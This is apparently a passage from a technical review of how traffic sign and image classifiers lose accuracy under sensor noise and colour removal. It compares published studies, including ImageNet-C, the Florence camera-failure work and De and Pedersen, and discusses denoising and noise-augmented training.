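The first term grows as the centres of the clouds move apart relative to their spread, and the second grows as their shapes differ. With a single score and equal spread $s$, only the first term remains. Centres 2$s$ apart then give a distance of 0.5, and centres 4$s$ apart give a distance of 2. The network's vulnerability to a confusion is

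$$v_{a,b} = 1 - \frac{d_{a,b}}{d_{\max}}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two types. There are 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions. Agarwal and colleagues called the quarter with the highest values highly vulnerable and the quarter with the lowest values least vulnerable.

They also built a cross-check from several smaller networks. One recognises the sign's shape and another its main colours. Their results determine which specialist network is used, such as one that recognises only danger signs. If the specialist's answer differs from the main network's, the system gives no answer. The last column of the table, calculated from the published detection rates, shows how many of the main network's errors this check missed.

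| Test images | Errors in 10,000 | Accuracy drop (points) | Share of errors in the most vulnerable quarter | Errors that passed the cross-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 388 | – | 73% | 65 |
| Contrast changed | 415 | 0.3 | 72% | 48 |
| Blurred | 565 | 1.8 | 75% | 102 |
| Brightened | 704 | 3.2 | 76% | 115 |
| Noisy | 788 | 4.0 | 72% | 196 |

Nearly three quarters of the errors fell into the most vulnerable quarter of confusions, with or without noise. Danger signs, for example, are all red-bordered triangles, and when the network misclassified one, it usually chose another danger sign. The measure is useful, even though it is unsurprising that a network's own scores predict its errors, because it needs only training images, so a developer can list the risky pairs before testing. It doesn't show which mistakes are dangerous, since the distance is the same in both directions. Reading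 a 30 km/h limit as 80 gets the same value as reading an 80 as 30.

Noise also produced some confusions that hardly ever occurred otherwise. In the least vulnerable quarter, errors rose from 1 to 27. The cross-check caught all of these, but overall it caught only 75% of the errors on noisy images, compared with 83% on clean ones. As a result, noise doubled the main network's errors but tripled the number that passed the check. The smaller networks receive the same noisy image, which probably makes them more likely to repeat the main network's mistake. Even without noise, the check withheld an answer on 561 images, 238 of which the main network had classified correctly.

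### Stronger noise on signs from three countries

Two studies from the University of Florence go well beyond this range. *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures* (Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2022) and the 2023 study that simulated missing colour interpolation have the same design. Both use the German dataset GTSRB, the Belgian BelgiumTSC and the Italian DITS. Because each country has its own signs, the researchers grouped the signs into nine broad categories based on shape, colour and content. The German and Belgian data each lack one of these categories.

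The 2023 paper used three CNNs pretrained on ImageNet (AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2) and trained them further on clean images of signs. It then applied 13 camera failures from Ceccarelli and Secci's list in 103 configurations. The paper gives the number of speckle noise settings as ten in one place and nine in another, but only nine fits the total of 103.

On clean images, the best single network reached 99.35% on the German signs, 99.72% on the Belgian and 96.03% on the Italian. Atif and colleagues found in 2022 that, among camera failures, noise, brightness, ice and a broken lens reduced accuracy the most. Noise remained among the hardest failures even when several video frames were combined. AlexNet, the oldest of the three networks, was the most accurate under noise on all three datasets.

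The 2023 study plots accuracy against noise levels from 0 to 5. The normally trained networks lost accuracy under noise on every dataset, and InceptionV3 failed soonest on the German signs. From level 0.6 upwards, it did no better than chance, which Atif and colleagues put at 12.5% for eight categories. That figure assumes categories of equal size, but danger signs make up 22% of HELLA's test images and signs that end a restriction less than 3%. A network that gave the same answer for every image could therefore score well above or below 12.5%.

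If the noise level is σ in the speckle formula, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the strongest speckle setting in ImageNet-C is level 0.6. At level 5, 42% of mid-grey values would then turn black and another 42% white, leaving little for any classifier to recognise. Only the low-noise end of these curves therefore applies to a camera that still produces a usable picture.

To explain why AlexNet did best, the researchers used LIME, a tool that marks the parts of an image that most influence the answer. In AlexNet these parts were spread across the sign, but in InceptionV3 they were mostly close together, so a scratch on the lens could cover all of them. This may explain the results for a broken lens. For noise, which affects the whole image equally, filter size is a more plausible reason. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11 × 11 pixels, while those of the other two networks are 3 × 3,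 and larger filters can average out more noise.

### The first ImageNet-C results

The original ImageNet-C results are from 2019 and cover networks that are no longer advanced, but later papers still use them for comparison. The table converts the published corruption errors into accuracy, averaged over the five severity levels.

| Network | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Average drop (points) |
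|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 11% | 11% | 8% | 47 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 21% | 19% | 12% | 55 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 23% | 21% | 16% | 50 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 29% | 27% | 23% | 50 |

ResNet-50 kept 35% of its clean accuracy under noise, while AlexNet kept only 17%, so by that measure robustness improved. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that it had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, because the newer networks lost about as many percentage points as AlexNet, even though AlexNet's clean accuracy was lower to begin with. ResNet-50 was still not very robust, since it misclassified seven in ten noisy images.

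Noise was also harder for ResNet-50 than most other corruptions. It misclassified 71 to 77% of the noisy images, compared with 32% when only the brightness changed. Of the 12 other corruptions, only frosted-glass blur was in the same range as noise, at 74%. Multigrid networks, which process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side in every layer, were clearly more accurate than ResNet-50 on noisy images, though slightly less accurate on clean ones.

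Hendrycks and Dietterich called convolutional networks "decidedly subhuman", although their paper includes no test with people. They cite two studies from 2017 that compared people with networks. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam found that people recognised images with Gaussian noise or blur better than the networks did, even after the networks had trained on those distortions. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that people and networks made different kinds of errors on noisy images. Both studies predate vision transformers, so they are weak evidence about how people compare with current models.

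### Networks in 2025 and 2026

The best image classifiers now lose far less accuracy. Kim and colleagues published clean and noisy accuracy for many vision transformers in 2025. The four models below have the same design, patch size and training recipe, and differ only in size.

| Vision transformer | Clean | With Gaussian noise | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5% | 40.3% | 35.1 |
| Small | 81.4% | 62.4% | 19.0 |
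| Base | 84.5% | 71.2% | 13.3 |
| Large | 85.8% | 76.6% | 9.2 |

Kim and colleagues compare changes in rank and conclude that patch size and image size matter much more than model size. When measured by accuracy, however, model size has a large effect. This matters for vehicles because their computers often have room only for a small network.

Training also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Five versions of the Base transformer, with the same patch and image size but different training, lost between 10.6 and 23.1 points. The versions that scored higher on clean images did not always score higher on noisy ones. One scored 81.8% on clean images and 60.9% on noisy ones, while another scored 79.2% and 62.2%.

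The largest pretrained models do well on corrupted images in general. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's image model, trained without labels, had the best result on ImageNet-C among the large models compared. That result covers all types of corruption, so it doesn't show how well the model handles noise alone. In *SwordBench*, a CLIP model's accuracy fell visibly from level 3 of Gaussian noise onward and from level 4 of shot noise onward. Level 3 of Gaussian noise corresponds to 46 grey levels, which is heavy grain.

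CNNs can also be very robust to noise on an easier task. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, reports that ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, scored 97.82% on clean images and 97.81% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels. Other networks with similar clean accuracy did much worse under the same noise. Handwriting has strong contrast and no background scenery, so ConvNeXt probably wouldn't be as robust when classifying a distant sign at dusk.

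ResNet-50, an older CNN, still loses a lot of accuracy under noise. *HOLE* (2025), a paper on interpreting what networks learn, compares it with a vision transformer on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 63.0%, and the transformer's from 96.0% to 91.5%. The transformer was already 6.5 points better on clean images, so some of the difference may come from training rather than design.

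### Why the losses are not comparable

Four of these results use Gaussian noise with a σ of around 0.1, and their accuracy losses range from almost nothing to 26.5 points. The fifth, from ImageNet-C, is an average over much stronger noise.

| Test | What the network classifies | σ | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *uTHCD-C*, ConvNeXt | Tamil characters | 0.12 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, CNN | 43 types of German sign | 0.01 to 0.10 | 96.1% | 92.1% |
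| *HOLE*, vision transformer | 10 kinds of object | 0.10 | 96.0% | 91.5% |
| *HOLE*, ResNet-50 | 10 kinds of object | 0.10 | 89.5% | 63.0% |
| Hendrycks and Dietterich, ResNet-50 | 1,000 kinds of object | 0.08 to 0.38 | 76.1% | 29% |

HELLA's range of σ ends below 0.12, the second level of ImageNet-C. If every σ in the range was equally likely, only 22% of the images had noise at least as strong as level 1. The 4-point loss for sign classifiers and the 47-point loss for ImageNet classifiers are therefore not directly comparable. On the milder scale for images of up to 32 pixels, though, the same range reaches level 5. *ConwayNet* adds four stronger levels to the standard scale, up to σ = 1.2, so the meaning of "severe noise" also varies between studies.

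There is no simple way to correct for image size when comparing accuracy losses under noise. A 224 × 224 photograph has about 22 times as many pixels as a 48 × 48 sign, which gives a network more values to average and could reduce the effect of noise. However, Kim and colleagues found that transformers often lost more accuracy on larger images.

The number of classes affects what counts as an error. In HELLA's test, mistaking one danger sign for another is an error, but in a test with broad categories it may count as correct. Since most of HELLA's errors were between similar signs, the same network would probably lose less accuracy on the eight German categories used by Atif and colleagues. The speckle noise Atif and colleagues used leaves black areas untouched, unlike Gaussian noise, so the two tests would differ even at the same σ.

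Two networks with the same design can also differ in accuracy under noise. Kim and colleagues trained several variants of ResNet-50 five times each. On photographs of pets, one variant averaged 38.1% accuracy under noise, with a standard deviation of 11.3 points across its five runs. The HELLA figures come from a single trained network, so another training run might have given a noticeably different loss of accuracy.

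### What recurs across the studies

The ranking of corruptions varies less between studies than the size of the losses does. Noise did the most damage in HELLA's test, was among the worst failures in Florence, and was among the hardest corruptions for ResNet-50. It also did the most damage in *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of networks that classify a driver's eyes as open or closed. These rankings depend on the chosen strength of each corruption, but it is unlikely that all four groups happened to make noise too strong.

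Impulse noise tends to reduce accuracy more than Gaussian noise. In *HOLE*, replacing 10% of the pixels with extreme values reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 10.0% and the transformer's to 62.0%, its worst result. *uTHCD-C* reports low accuracy under impulse noise for all its networks. However, the impulse noise in *HOLE* was stronger than the Gaussian noise. Replacing 10% of mid-grey values with black or white gives a typical change of 0.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.16 per value, compared with 0.1 for the Gaussian noise. In ImageNet-C, the two kinds of noise are about equal by this measure, but every network in the original table still did worse on impulse noise. A few extreme values therefore seem to cause more harm than many small errors.

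Under noise, some networks lose accuracy gradually, while others begin to give nearly every image the same label. *Beyond aggregate scores* reports both patterns in networks that classify eyes as open or closed. It uses macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and then averages the classes, with 1 as the best score. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, scored 0.97 under mild noise and 0.81 under severe noise. MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2, two CNNs designed for small devices, classified every open eye as closed under mild noise and scored 0.46. EfficientFormer-L1, another compact network, labelled nearly every eye open under moderate noise. In a car, a monitor that always reported closed eyes would give constant false alarms, and one that always reported open eyes would never warn a sleeping driver.

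Plain accuracy can hide such a collapse. If a network labels every eye closed, a macro-F1 of 0.46 implies that about 86% of the test images show closed eyes. Its accuracy would then also be about 86%, even though its output no longer depends on the image. In CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, a network that always predicts one class scores 10.0%, the same accuracy that *HOLE* reports for ResNet-50.

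Batch normalisation may be part of the cause. MobileNetV3, ShuffleNetV2, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 all use it, so they rescale noisy images with averages stored from training. DeiT-Tiny, ConvNeXt and the transformer in *HOLE* calculate these averages separately for each image, and AlexNet has no batch normalisation. But the networks differ in many other ways, and in the ImageNet-C results VGG-19 was more accurate under all three kinds of noise with batch normalisation than without it.

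## What happens when colour is removed?

A classifier can fail on colourless images for two reasons. Colour may have been the only difference between two classes, so no network could separate them without it. Or the image may contain enough information to classify it correctly but look unlike the images the network learned from, which is a distribution shift. Retraining can correct a distribution shift, but it can't restore information the camera didn't record.

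### Lost information or unfamiliar images?

To tell these causes apart, a tester needs two networks of the same design. One learns from colour images, and the tester measures its accuracy on colour images ($A_{cc}$) and on greyscale copies ($A_{cg}$). The other learns from greyscale images and classifies greyscale images ($A_{gg}$). The accuracy drop of the colour-trained network then splits into two parts:

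$$A_{cc}-A_{cg} = \underbrace{(A_{cc}-A_{gg})}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{(A_{gg}-A_{cg})}_{\text{distribution shift}}$$

Suppose the colour-trained network scores 98% in colour and 88% in greyscale, and the greyscale-trained network scores 96.5% in greyscale. Lost information then accounts for 1.5 points of the 10-point drop, and distribution shift accounts for the other 8.5. This split is an estimate, because $A_{gg}$ depends on what one network design learned from greyscale images, and the images may contain useful information that it missed. Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, so confirming a gap of about one point takes several runs.

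Removing colour can make a classifier less accurate because the images contain less information and because they may differ from the images the network was trained on. A camera with an RCCC filter, which records only brightness and red, causes only the first problem if developers train the network on that camera's images. A Bayer filter that fails on the road causes both problems.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained a CNN modelled on VGG16 to classify CIFAR-10's small photographs of ten kinds of object. It reached 88.9% accuracy with all three colour channels. Networks trained and tested on a single channel did only about 2% worse.

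Ivan also scrambled the images by swapping each pixel with a random one nearby, using the same swaps in every channel. As the swap distance increased and shapes became harder to recognise, the single-channel networks fell much further behind the colour network. Colour therefore seems to be a backup cue that matters more when shape is unclear. The same may hold for a distant or blurred traffic sign, although scrambling pixels differs from blurring them.

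The 2011 competition on the German traffic sign benchmark gives a rough estimate of how much colour helps. Sermanet and LeCun's network, which did not use colour, scored 1.15 percentage points below the winning committee of colour networks. Some of that difference must come from the network designs and the use of a committee, so colour probably added about a point or less on daylight images.

### What a missing channel does to the first layer

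Each filter in the first layer adds up a red, a green and a blue term. Some filters have weights of similar size and sign for all three channels and so respond to brightness. Others compare colours. A simple example at a single pixel is a filter for red:

$$z = R - \tfrac{1}{2}G - \tfrac{1}{2}B$$

The filter's weights sum to zero, so grey and white surfaces give no response. The table shows its output for the red and blue example signs used earlier, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and no normalisation.

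| Surface | Full colour | Greyscale | Red zeroed | Green zeroed | Only red left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red sign | 0.65 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Blue sign | −0.37 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.22 | 0.12 |
| White | 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

After greyscale conversion, the filter outputs zero everywhere. The network loses a cue, but the filter gave the same output in training whenever the camera filmed a grey road or a white van. Zeroing the green channel is worse, because the remaining weights no longer sum to zero. White now gives 0.50, nearly as much as a red sign did in full colour, and bright grey surfaces give a weaker false signal. With only the red channel left, white produces a stronger response than the red sign.

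Removing colour affects brightness filters less. If a filter weights all three channels equally, zeroing one lowers its response to an edge between grey and white by a third. The response to a coloured edge can fall further. For the edge between the red sign and white, it falls from 0.65 in full colour to 0.07 when only the red channel is left, because both surfaces are bright in red.

By this arithmetic, greyscale conversion should usually do less harm than zeroing one channel, even though it leaves one measured value per pixel instead of two.

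### Colour removal on ImageNet

De and Pedersen tested this on a large scale in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, dropped those without colour, and altered the remaining 49,101 in 15 ways. They then ran pretrained networks on them without retraining. The table gives the accuracy of four of these networks.

| Alteration | AlexNet | MobileNet | ResNet | EfficientNet-B7 |
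|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 71.9% | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Saturation set to zero (greyscale) | 32.6% | 56.4% | 67.4% | 79.7% |
| Red zeroed | 12.8% | 49.0% | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Green zeroed | 4.2% | 33.2% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Blue zeroed | 23.3% | 55.6% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| Only red left | 4.4% | 28.6% | 43.3% | 71.6% |
| Only green left | 4.6% | 32.8% | 44.4% | 76.1% |
| Only blue left | 0.9% | 9.9% | 18.6% | 61.6% |

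The prediction holds for the three older networks. ResNet loses 11 points in greyscale but 30 when only the green channel is missing. EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network, performs about equally well on greyscale images and on images that lack red or blue.

Some of the 11 points in the greyscale row may come from lost contrast instead of from the missing colour. De and Pedersen removed colour by setting saturation to zero in the HSV colour space, which describes a pixel by hue, saturation and value. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue numbers, so all three become equal to that maximum, and bright colours lose much of their contrast with a white background. The red example sign (200, 30, 40) turns into a light grey of 200, whereas the usual weighted sum gives a dark grey of 82. A pure red of (255, 0, 0) turns white.

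The wrong answers suggest distribution shift. When only blue was left, the networks mostly predicted underwater classes such as jellyfish, or dimly lit night scenes. When De and Pedersen set the hue to zero, which gives everything a reddish tinge, the networks tended to predict classes such as meat market, pomegranate and red wine. Missing information alone would not explain this bias towards red things.

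Two other alterations in the study allow a closer comparison. The colour spaces CIELAB and YCbCr each separate brightness from two colour values. In both, one of these values (called *a* in CIELAB and Cr in YCbCr) mainly carries the redness of the pixel. Setting *a* to zero cost ResNet 6 points, and setting Cr to zero cost it 39, although the two operations discard similar information. The likely explanation is the number zero itself. In CIELAB, zero means neither red nor green. In the usual 8-bit form of YCbCr, the neutral value is 128, and red is computed as

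$$R = Y + 1.402\,(C_r - 128)$$

Setting Cr to zero therefore lowers red by 179 levels in every pixel and raises green by 91, which agrees with the cyan tinge De and Pedersen describe. The tint would then account for most of the 39-point loss.

EfficientNet-B7 is a larger network from the same family as EfficientNet-B0, and it scores 8 points higher on clean images. With only the blue channel left, B0 scores 18.0% and B7 scores 61.6%. The blue channel must therefore contain enough information to classify at least three fifths of the images, so B0's failure can't be due mainly to missing information. B7 also takes larger images, which may help it, but the 8-point gap on clean images already includes any advantage this gives it there.

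These networks date from 2021 or earlier, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many birds and fruits, for which colour matters more than it does for a lorry, so the figures don't reliably apply to a sign classifier. The order of the alterations is more likely to apply, because it follows from how colour filters work.

### Adding a tint without removing anything

A follow-up study, *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Hu and Shi, 2022), shows the effect that distribution shift alone can have. Hu and Shi laid a transparent colour over each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They used 27 colours, one for every combination of 0, 127 and 255 in the three channels, all at a transparency of 0.4. The overlay scales all differences between pixels by the same factor and adds a constant to each channel. Anyone who knew the colour could undo this, apart from rounding, so the image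 keeps practically all its information.

ResNet50 scored 85.8% on the original pictures. A mid-grey overlay reduced this to 81.9%, a green one to 51.7% and a magenta one to 49.3%. All three overlays reduce contrast equally, so the 33-point gap between grey and magenta is due to the tint alone. GoogLeNet, an older network, scored only 75.9% on the original pictures but kept at least 64.0% with every colour. It was also the best of the six older networks in De and Pedersen's blue-only test.

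Hu and Shi note that a green tint did more harm than red or blue, and suspect that the training set has too many green pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the result for magenta, which contains no green and was even worse for ResNet50. If anything, training on many green pictures should help a network classify them. The scores on clean pictures are also suspiciously high. AlexNet reached 71.6%, compared with 56.7% in De and Pedersen's study, so Hu and Shi may have taken many of their pictures from ImageNet's training data. The tints can still be compared with each other because they were all applied to the same pictures.

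### Which signs depend on colour?

Sign designers usually give drivers more than one cue to a sign's meaning, partly because some drivers are colour-blind. No two of the 43 sign types in the German benchmark differ in colour alone.

| Sign | Colour | What greyscale conversion leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Red | Octagon and the word |
| Give way | Red border | Triangle pointing down |
| Priority road | Yellow centre | Diamond, the only one in the set |
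| Speed limits | Red rim | Dark ring and digits |
| Compulsory direction | Blue | White arrow on a dark disc |
| No entry | Red | White bar on a dark disc |
| Traffic lights ahead | Red, yellow and green dots | Triangle with a column of dots |

Without colour, the remaining cue is sometimes weak. The red and blue example colours have almost the same grey value, so a no-entry sign and a compulsory-direction sign become nearly identical dark discs. Only the white symbol distinguishes them, and a few pixels of blur may be enough to obscure it. The signs for traffic lights ahead and general danger can be even harder to tell apart. Both use the same kind of triangle, and in colour the three differently coloured dots of the first are distinct from the exclamation mark of the second. In greyscale and at a distance, both symbols can look like a short upright stroke.

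A network may also fail to recognise a sign by its shape when the colour is missing. In the 2011 competition, the priority-road sign accounted for more than 15% of the winning committee's few errors, even though its diamond shape alone identifies it. Some of these errors were on overexposed images that had lost most of their yellow. The Mobileye camera that accepted projected signs in impossible colours would presumably lose little from greyscale conversion, but it also failed to use colour to reject the fakes.

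Other countries do have pairs that depend on colour. In the United States, permanent warning signs are yellow diamonds and temporary ones at road works are orange diamonds, some with the same symbol. A yellow of (250, 200, 0) becomes a grey of 192, and an orange of (250, 120, 0) becomes a grey of 145. If shade lowers the yellow sign's values by a quarter, its grey falls to 144, almost the same as that of the unshaded orange sign. More training on greyscale images would not help a classifier tell the two apart from the sign alone.

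The sign studies from Florence fall between these cases. Atif and colleagues simulated a missing Bayer filter by converting images to greyscale, but colour helps to define their nine sign categories, which include blue rectangles and white circles, so the conversion removes a property the classifier is meant to recognise.

Sorting signs into broad categories makes a noise test easier, but it can make a colour test harder than the name "No Bayer Filter" suggests. A network that must name each of 43 signs has to learn the symbols. One that only has to recognise a blue rectangle may learn little more than "blue", because all the signs in that category share the colour but have different symbols. Even so, greyscale conversion was not among the four failures that Atif and colleagues found most damaging in 2022. Blue areas still come out dark and white ones light, so a network can often infer the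 category from the pattern of brightness.

### Car detectors that nearly stopped working

Ceccarelli and Secci found the largest reported effect of colour removal in driving. They tested six object detectors on street scenes from the KITTI dataset, recorded in and around Karlsruhe. Each detector had to draw a box around every car, and a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least 70%. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. Average precision (AP) is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall.

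The researchers tested the four single-camera detectors on 480 images. The other two detectors use a pair of cameras to estimate depth. The researchers tested these on 500 images and altered the picture from only one of the two cameras.

| Detector | Cameras | Clean AP | "No Bayer filter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastBox | 1 | 86.6% | below 10% |
| SqueezeDet | 1 | 86.5% | below 10% |
| SqueezeDet+ | 1 | 88.8% | below 10% |
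| ResNet50 | 1 | 87.9% | below 10% |
| DSGN, flat boxes (2D) | 2 | 89.7% | 3% lower |
| DSGN, boxes in space (3D) | 2 | 70.8% | 19% lower |
| Disp R-CNN | 2 | 89.9% (2D), 57.9% (3D) | failed to run |

Noise had a much gentler effect. Ceccarelli and Secci added Gaussian noise at ten levels, and AP declined gradually as the level rose.

None of the detectors had trained with altered colours. That would make some loss unsurprising, but a fall in AP from nearly 90% to below 10% is hard to believe for greyscale images of cars, since many cars are already black, white or grey, and so is the road. The single-camera detectors still had an AP between 21% and 41% in the worst of the five rain simulations, which covered the view with drops. On ImageNet, where colour matters more, even AlexNet lost less than half its accuracy when the images were converted to greyscale.

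A driving agent in the same study also performed far better. *Python Image Failures*, the code that Secci and Ceccarelli published with their work, lists the agent's results in the Carla simulator. Without the Bayer filter, the agent completed 74% of its longer drives, compared with 90% on clean images, and 98% of its straight drives and single turns, compared with 100%. It had trained with colour changes, which probably helped. The 16-point drop on longer drives was a difference of eight drives out of 50. Still, 200 dead pixels had about the same effect on the agent.

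The paper's description of how the images were altered allows another explanation. According to its table of implementation details, the researchers multiplied the pixels by the three greyscale weights, 0.2989, 0.5870 and 0.1140. If they then added the three products, the image became greyscale. If they only scaled each channel by its own weight, white became (76, 150, 29), a dark green, and the image kept nearly all its colour information. The sample picture in the paper is colourless, which suggests that they added the products.

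The published code does add up the channels, but neither of its two greyscale scripts produces the three equal channels that a colour network expects. One produces a single channel, and the other produces two, for brightness and opacity. According to a comment in the code, users should choose whichever suits their detector. Many image-loading programs automatically turn a single channel into three equal ones, and a detector that used such a program would have received a proper greyscale image. A detector that didn't might have stopped with an error or misread the numbers. The first script also displays its result without specifying a grey palette, so the plotting library would show it in false colours from purple to yellow. If the test images were saved that way, the detectors would have received street scenes in colours unlike those in their training images. The scripts only display one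 sample picture, so we can't tell from them which images the detectors actually received.

Two results from the experiment make a format problem more plausible. Disp R-CNN failed to run at all on these images, as programs often do when an array has an unexpected shape. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated missing colour interpolation, their method doubled the image's height and width. The single-camera detectors then scored 0%, and the researchers attributed this to the size of the images.

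There is some evidence that processing faults did not cause the low scores. The researchers chose only detectors that output boxes in a standard format, so that they could inspect samples and check that low scores came from wrong detections. This check would catch a missing or unreadable output file. It would be less likely to catch an image that the program had loaded wrongly, because the detector would still produce boxes, but in the wrong places.

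The DSGN detector estimates depth by matching features between the left and right images, and in this test only one of the two had lost its colour. That mismatch may explain why the 3D score fell so much more than the 2D score. The 3D loss might have been smaller if both images had lost their colour, because they would have resembled each other more.

Lost colour alone is therefore unlikely to explain scores below 10%, and the figure shouldn't be used to estimate how much worse a car would detect objects without its Bayer filter. The altered images are public, so anyone can check whether they have three equal channels. If not, the test would have to be repeated with images that do. If the channels are equal, the next step would be to retrain one of the detectors on greyscale images to measure how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar input.

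## What makes a classifier less sensitive, and at what cost?

Developers can clean up images before the network receives them, train the network on corrupted images, combine several frames, or reject images that are too poor to classify. Each measure lowers accuracy on clean images, takes more computing time or reduces the number of signs the system classifies.

### Denoising before classification

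Rodner, Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Recognition in the Noisy Wild*, tested denoising on photographs of 200 North American bird species. Telling similar birds apart depends on fine detail, as does reading the digits on a distant sign. On clean images, AlexNet classified 62.6% of the birds correctly and VGG19 81.3%. Turning 4% of the pixels black lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and VGG19's by about 10.

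The researchers smoothed AlexNet's test images with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, a weighted average that gives most of the weight to the central pixel. By the earlier filter formula, their narrowest version lowers independent noise to 64% of its original level. This version improved accuracy when more than 2% of the pixels were black or when Gaussian noise had a variance above 10, but it lowered accuracy on clean images. (The paper specifies noise by its standard deviation elsewhere. If the 10 is also a standard deviation, the threshold is 10 grey levels rather than about 3.) A wider filter made the network's answers more stable but more often wrong. Morphological closing, which fills in small dark specks, helped a little under strong noise, but less than the narrow filter.

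A smoothing filter blurs thin strokes along with specks of noise. In a car, the image signal processor (ISP) has normally reduced the noise already, so a second filter would mostly remove detail. A second filter makes more sense as a fallback that the system switches on when the measured noise is high.

### Training on noisy images

Rodner and colleagues also tried dropout at the input, which sets each pixel value to zero with a probability of 0.1 during training. This made AlexNet much more accurate on noisy images but less accurate on clean ones. They recommend the method only when the classifier will be used on images much noisier than its training images.

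Later studies reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, added Gaussian noise to one randomly placed square of each training image. The network must classify the image despite the noise in the square, but can still learn from fine detail outside it. In the table, mCE is relative to the same network trained without noise, so these values aren't comparable with those based on AlexNet.

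| Network | Noise in training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| | Whole image | 94.1% | 89% | 99% |
| | Patch | 96.6% | 80% | 86% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | 76.4% | 100% | 100% |
| | Whole image | 75.6% | 90% | 99% |
| | Patch | 76.0% | 87% | 97% |

ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of accuracy on clean images when trained with patches of random noise, although the paper's title describes the method as improving robustness "Without Sacrificing Accuracy". Lopes and colleagues chose the most robust settings that still met a minimum clean accuracy, so the size of the loss partly depends on where they set that minimum. When they added the patches to AutoAugment, a ready-made mix of image alterations, ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images also improved, from 77.0% to 77.3%.

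Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, again added noise to the whole image, and tuned its strength. They continued training an already trained ResNet-50, leaving half of every batch clean. The best single noise level was σ = 0.5, or 128 grey levels, stronger than level 5 of ImageNet-C. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The noise column in the table below is calculated from the published averages with and without the three noise corruptions.

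| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | 3 noise corruptions | 12 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise at the five test levels | 76.1% | 65% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 59% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise with local correlation | 76.1% | 64% | 47.0% |
| Learned noise plus stylised images | 74.1% | 61% | 50.6% |
| AugMix (mixed image alterations, no added noise) | 77.5% | 40% | 50.4% |

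Noise training more than doubled accuracy on noisy images, but raised it by only 3 to 5 points on images with blur, weather or digital corruptions. Earlier studies had found that noise training helped little or not at all with other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of these studies used far stronger noise, and that another trained from scratch and added noise to every image.

For the "learned noise" rows, a small second network searches for the noise distribution that causes the most errors, and the classifier trains on that noise. Allowing the noise to correlate within 3 × 3 pixels makes it more like the blotches that colour interpolation leaves in camera images, although it is still chosen to exploit the classifier's weaknesses rather than to match a sensor. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations instead scored 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points less than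 the normally trained network.

By 2025, the large pretrained models described earlier had surpassed these results. Work on training methods has continued, for instance in *BIRD* (2025) and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Training with noise takes longer but adds no computation on the road, so it remains attractive for vehicles whose computers have room only for a small network.

### Retraining on simulated camera failures

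In 2023, Atif and colleagues applied the same approach to the camera failures they had simulated on traffic signs. They trained each of their three CNNs once on clean signs and once on clean signs plus copies with all 103 failure settings. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each test, before and after this retraining.

| Test images | German signs | Italian signs | Belgian signs |
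|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.4% → 100% | 96.0% → 99.2% | 99.7% → 99.9% |
| Speckle noise, worst level | 41.9% → 99.9% | 31.7% → 64.9% | 22.8% → 85.9% |
| Greyscale | 86.1% → 100% | 81.2% → 98.2% | 59.8% → 98.6% |

Errors on clean images of German traffic signs fell from 82 to 0 out of 12,570. On a noise scale from 0 to 5, accuracy stayed above 90% at all levels below 1. Unlike the 2016 bird classifier, these networks improved on both noisy and clean images.

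With no errors in $n$ independent images, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 0.02% for the 12,570 images here. But these images show about 419 physical signs, and if each sign counted only once, the limit would be 0.7%.

The retrained network also received more weight updates, possibly about a hundred times as many, because its enlarged training set had up to 104 versions of every image and both networks were trained for ten passes through their own sets. Some of the improvement on clean images may come from this longer training. Training the ordinary network for equally many updates, using the usual small shifts and changes of scale, would test this.

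The test signs were new to the network, but the program altered them with the same 103 failure settings used in training, including the same 36 pictures of dirt. The results therefore show how well a network classifies images with failures its developers anticipated. A scratch with a different shape or a noise level between the trained ones would be a harder test.

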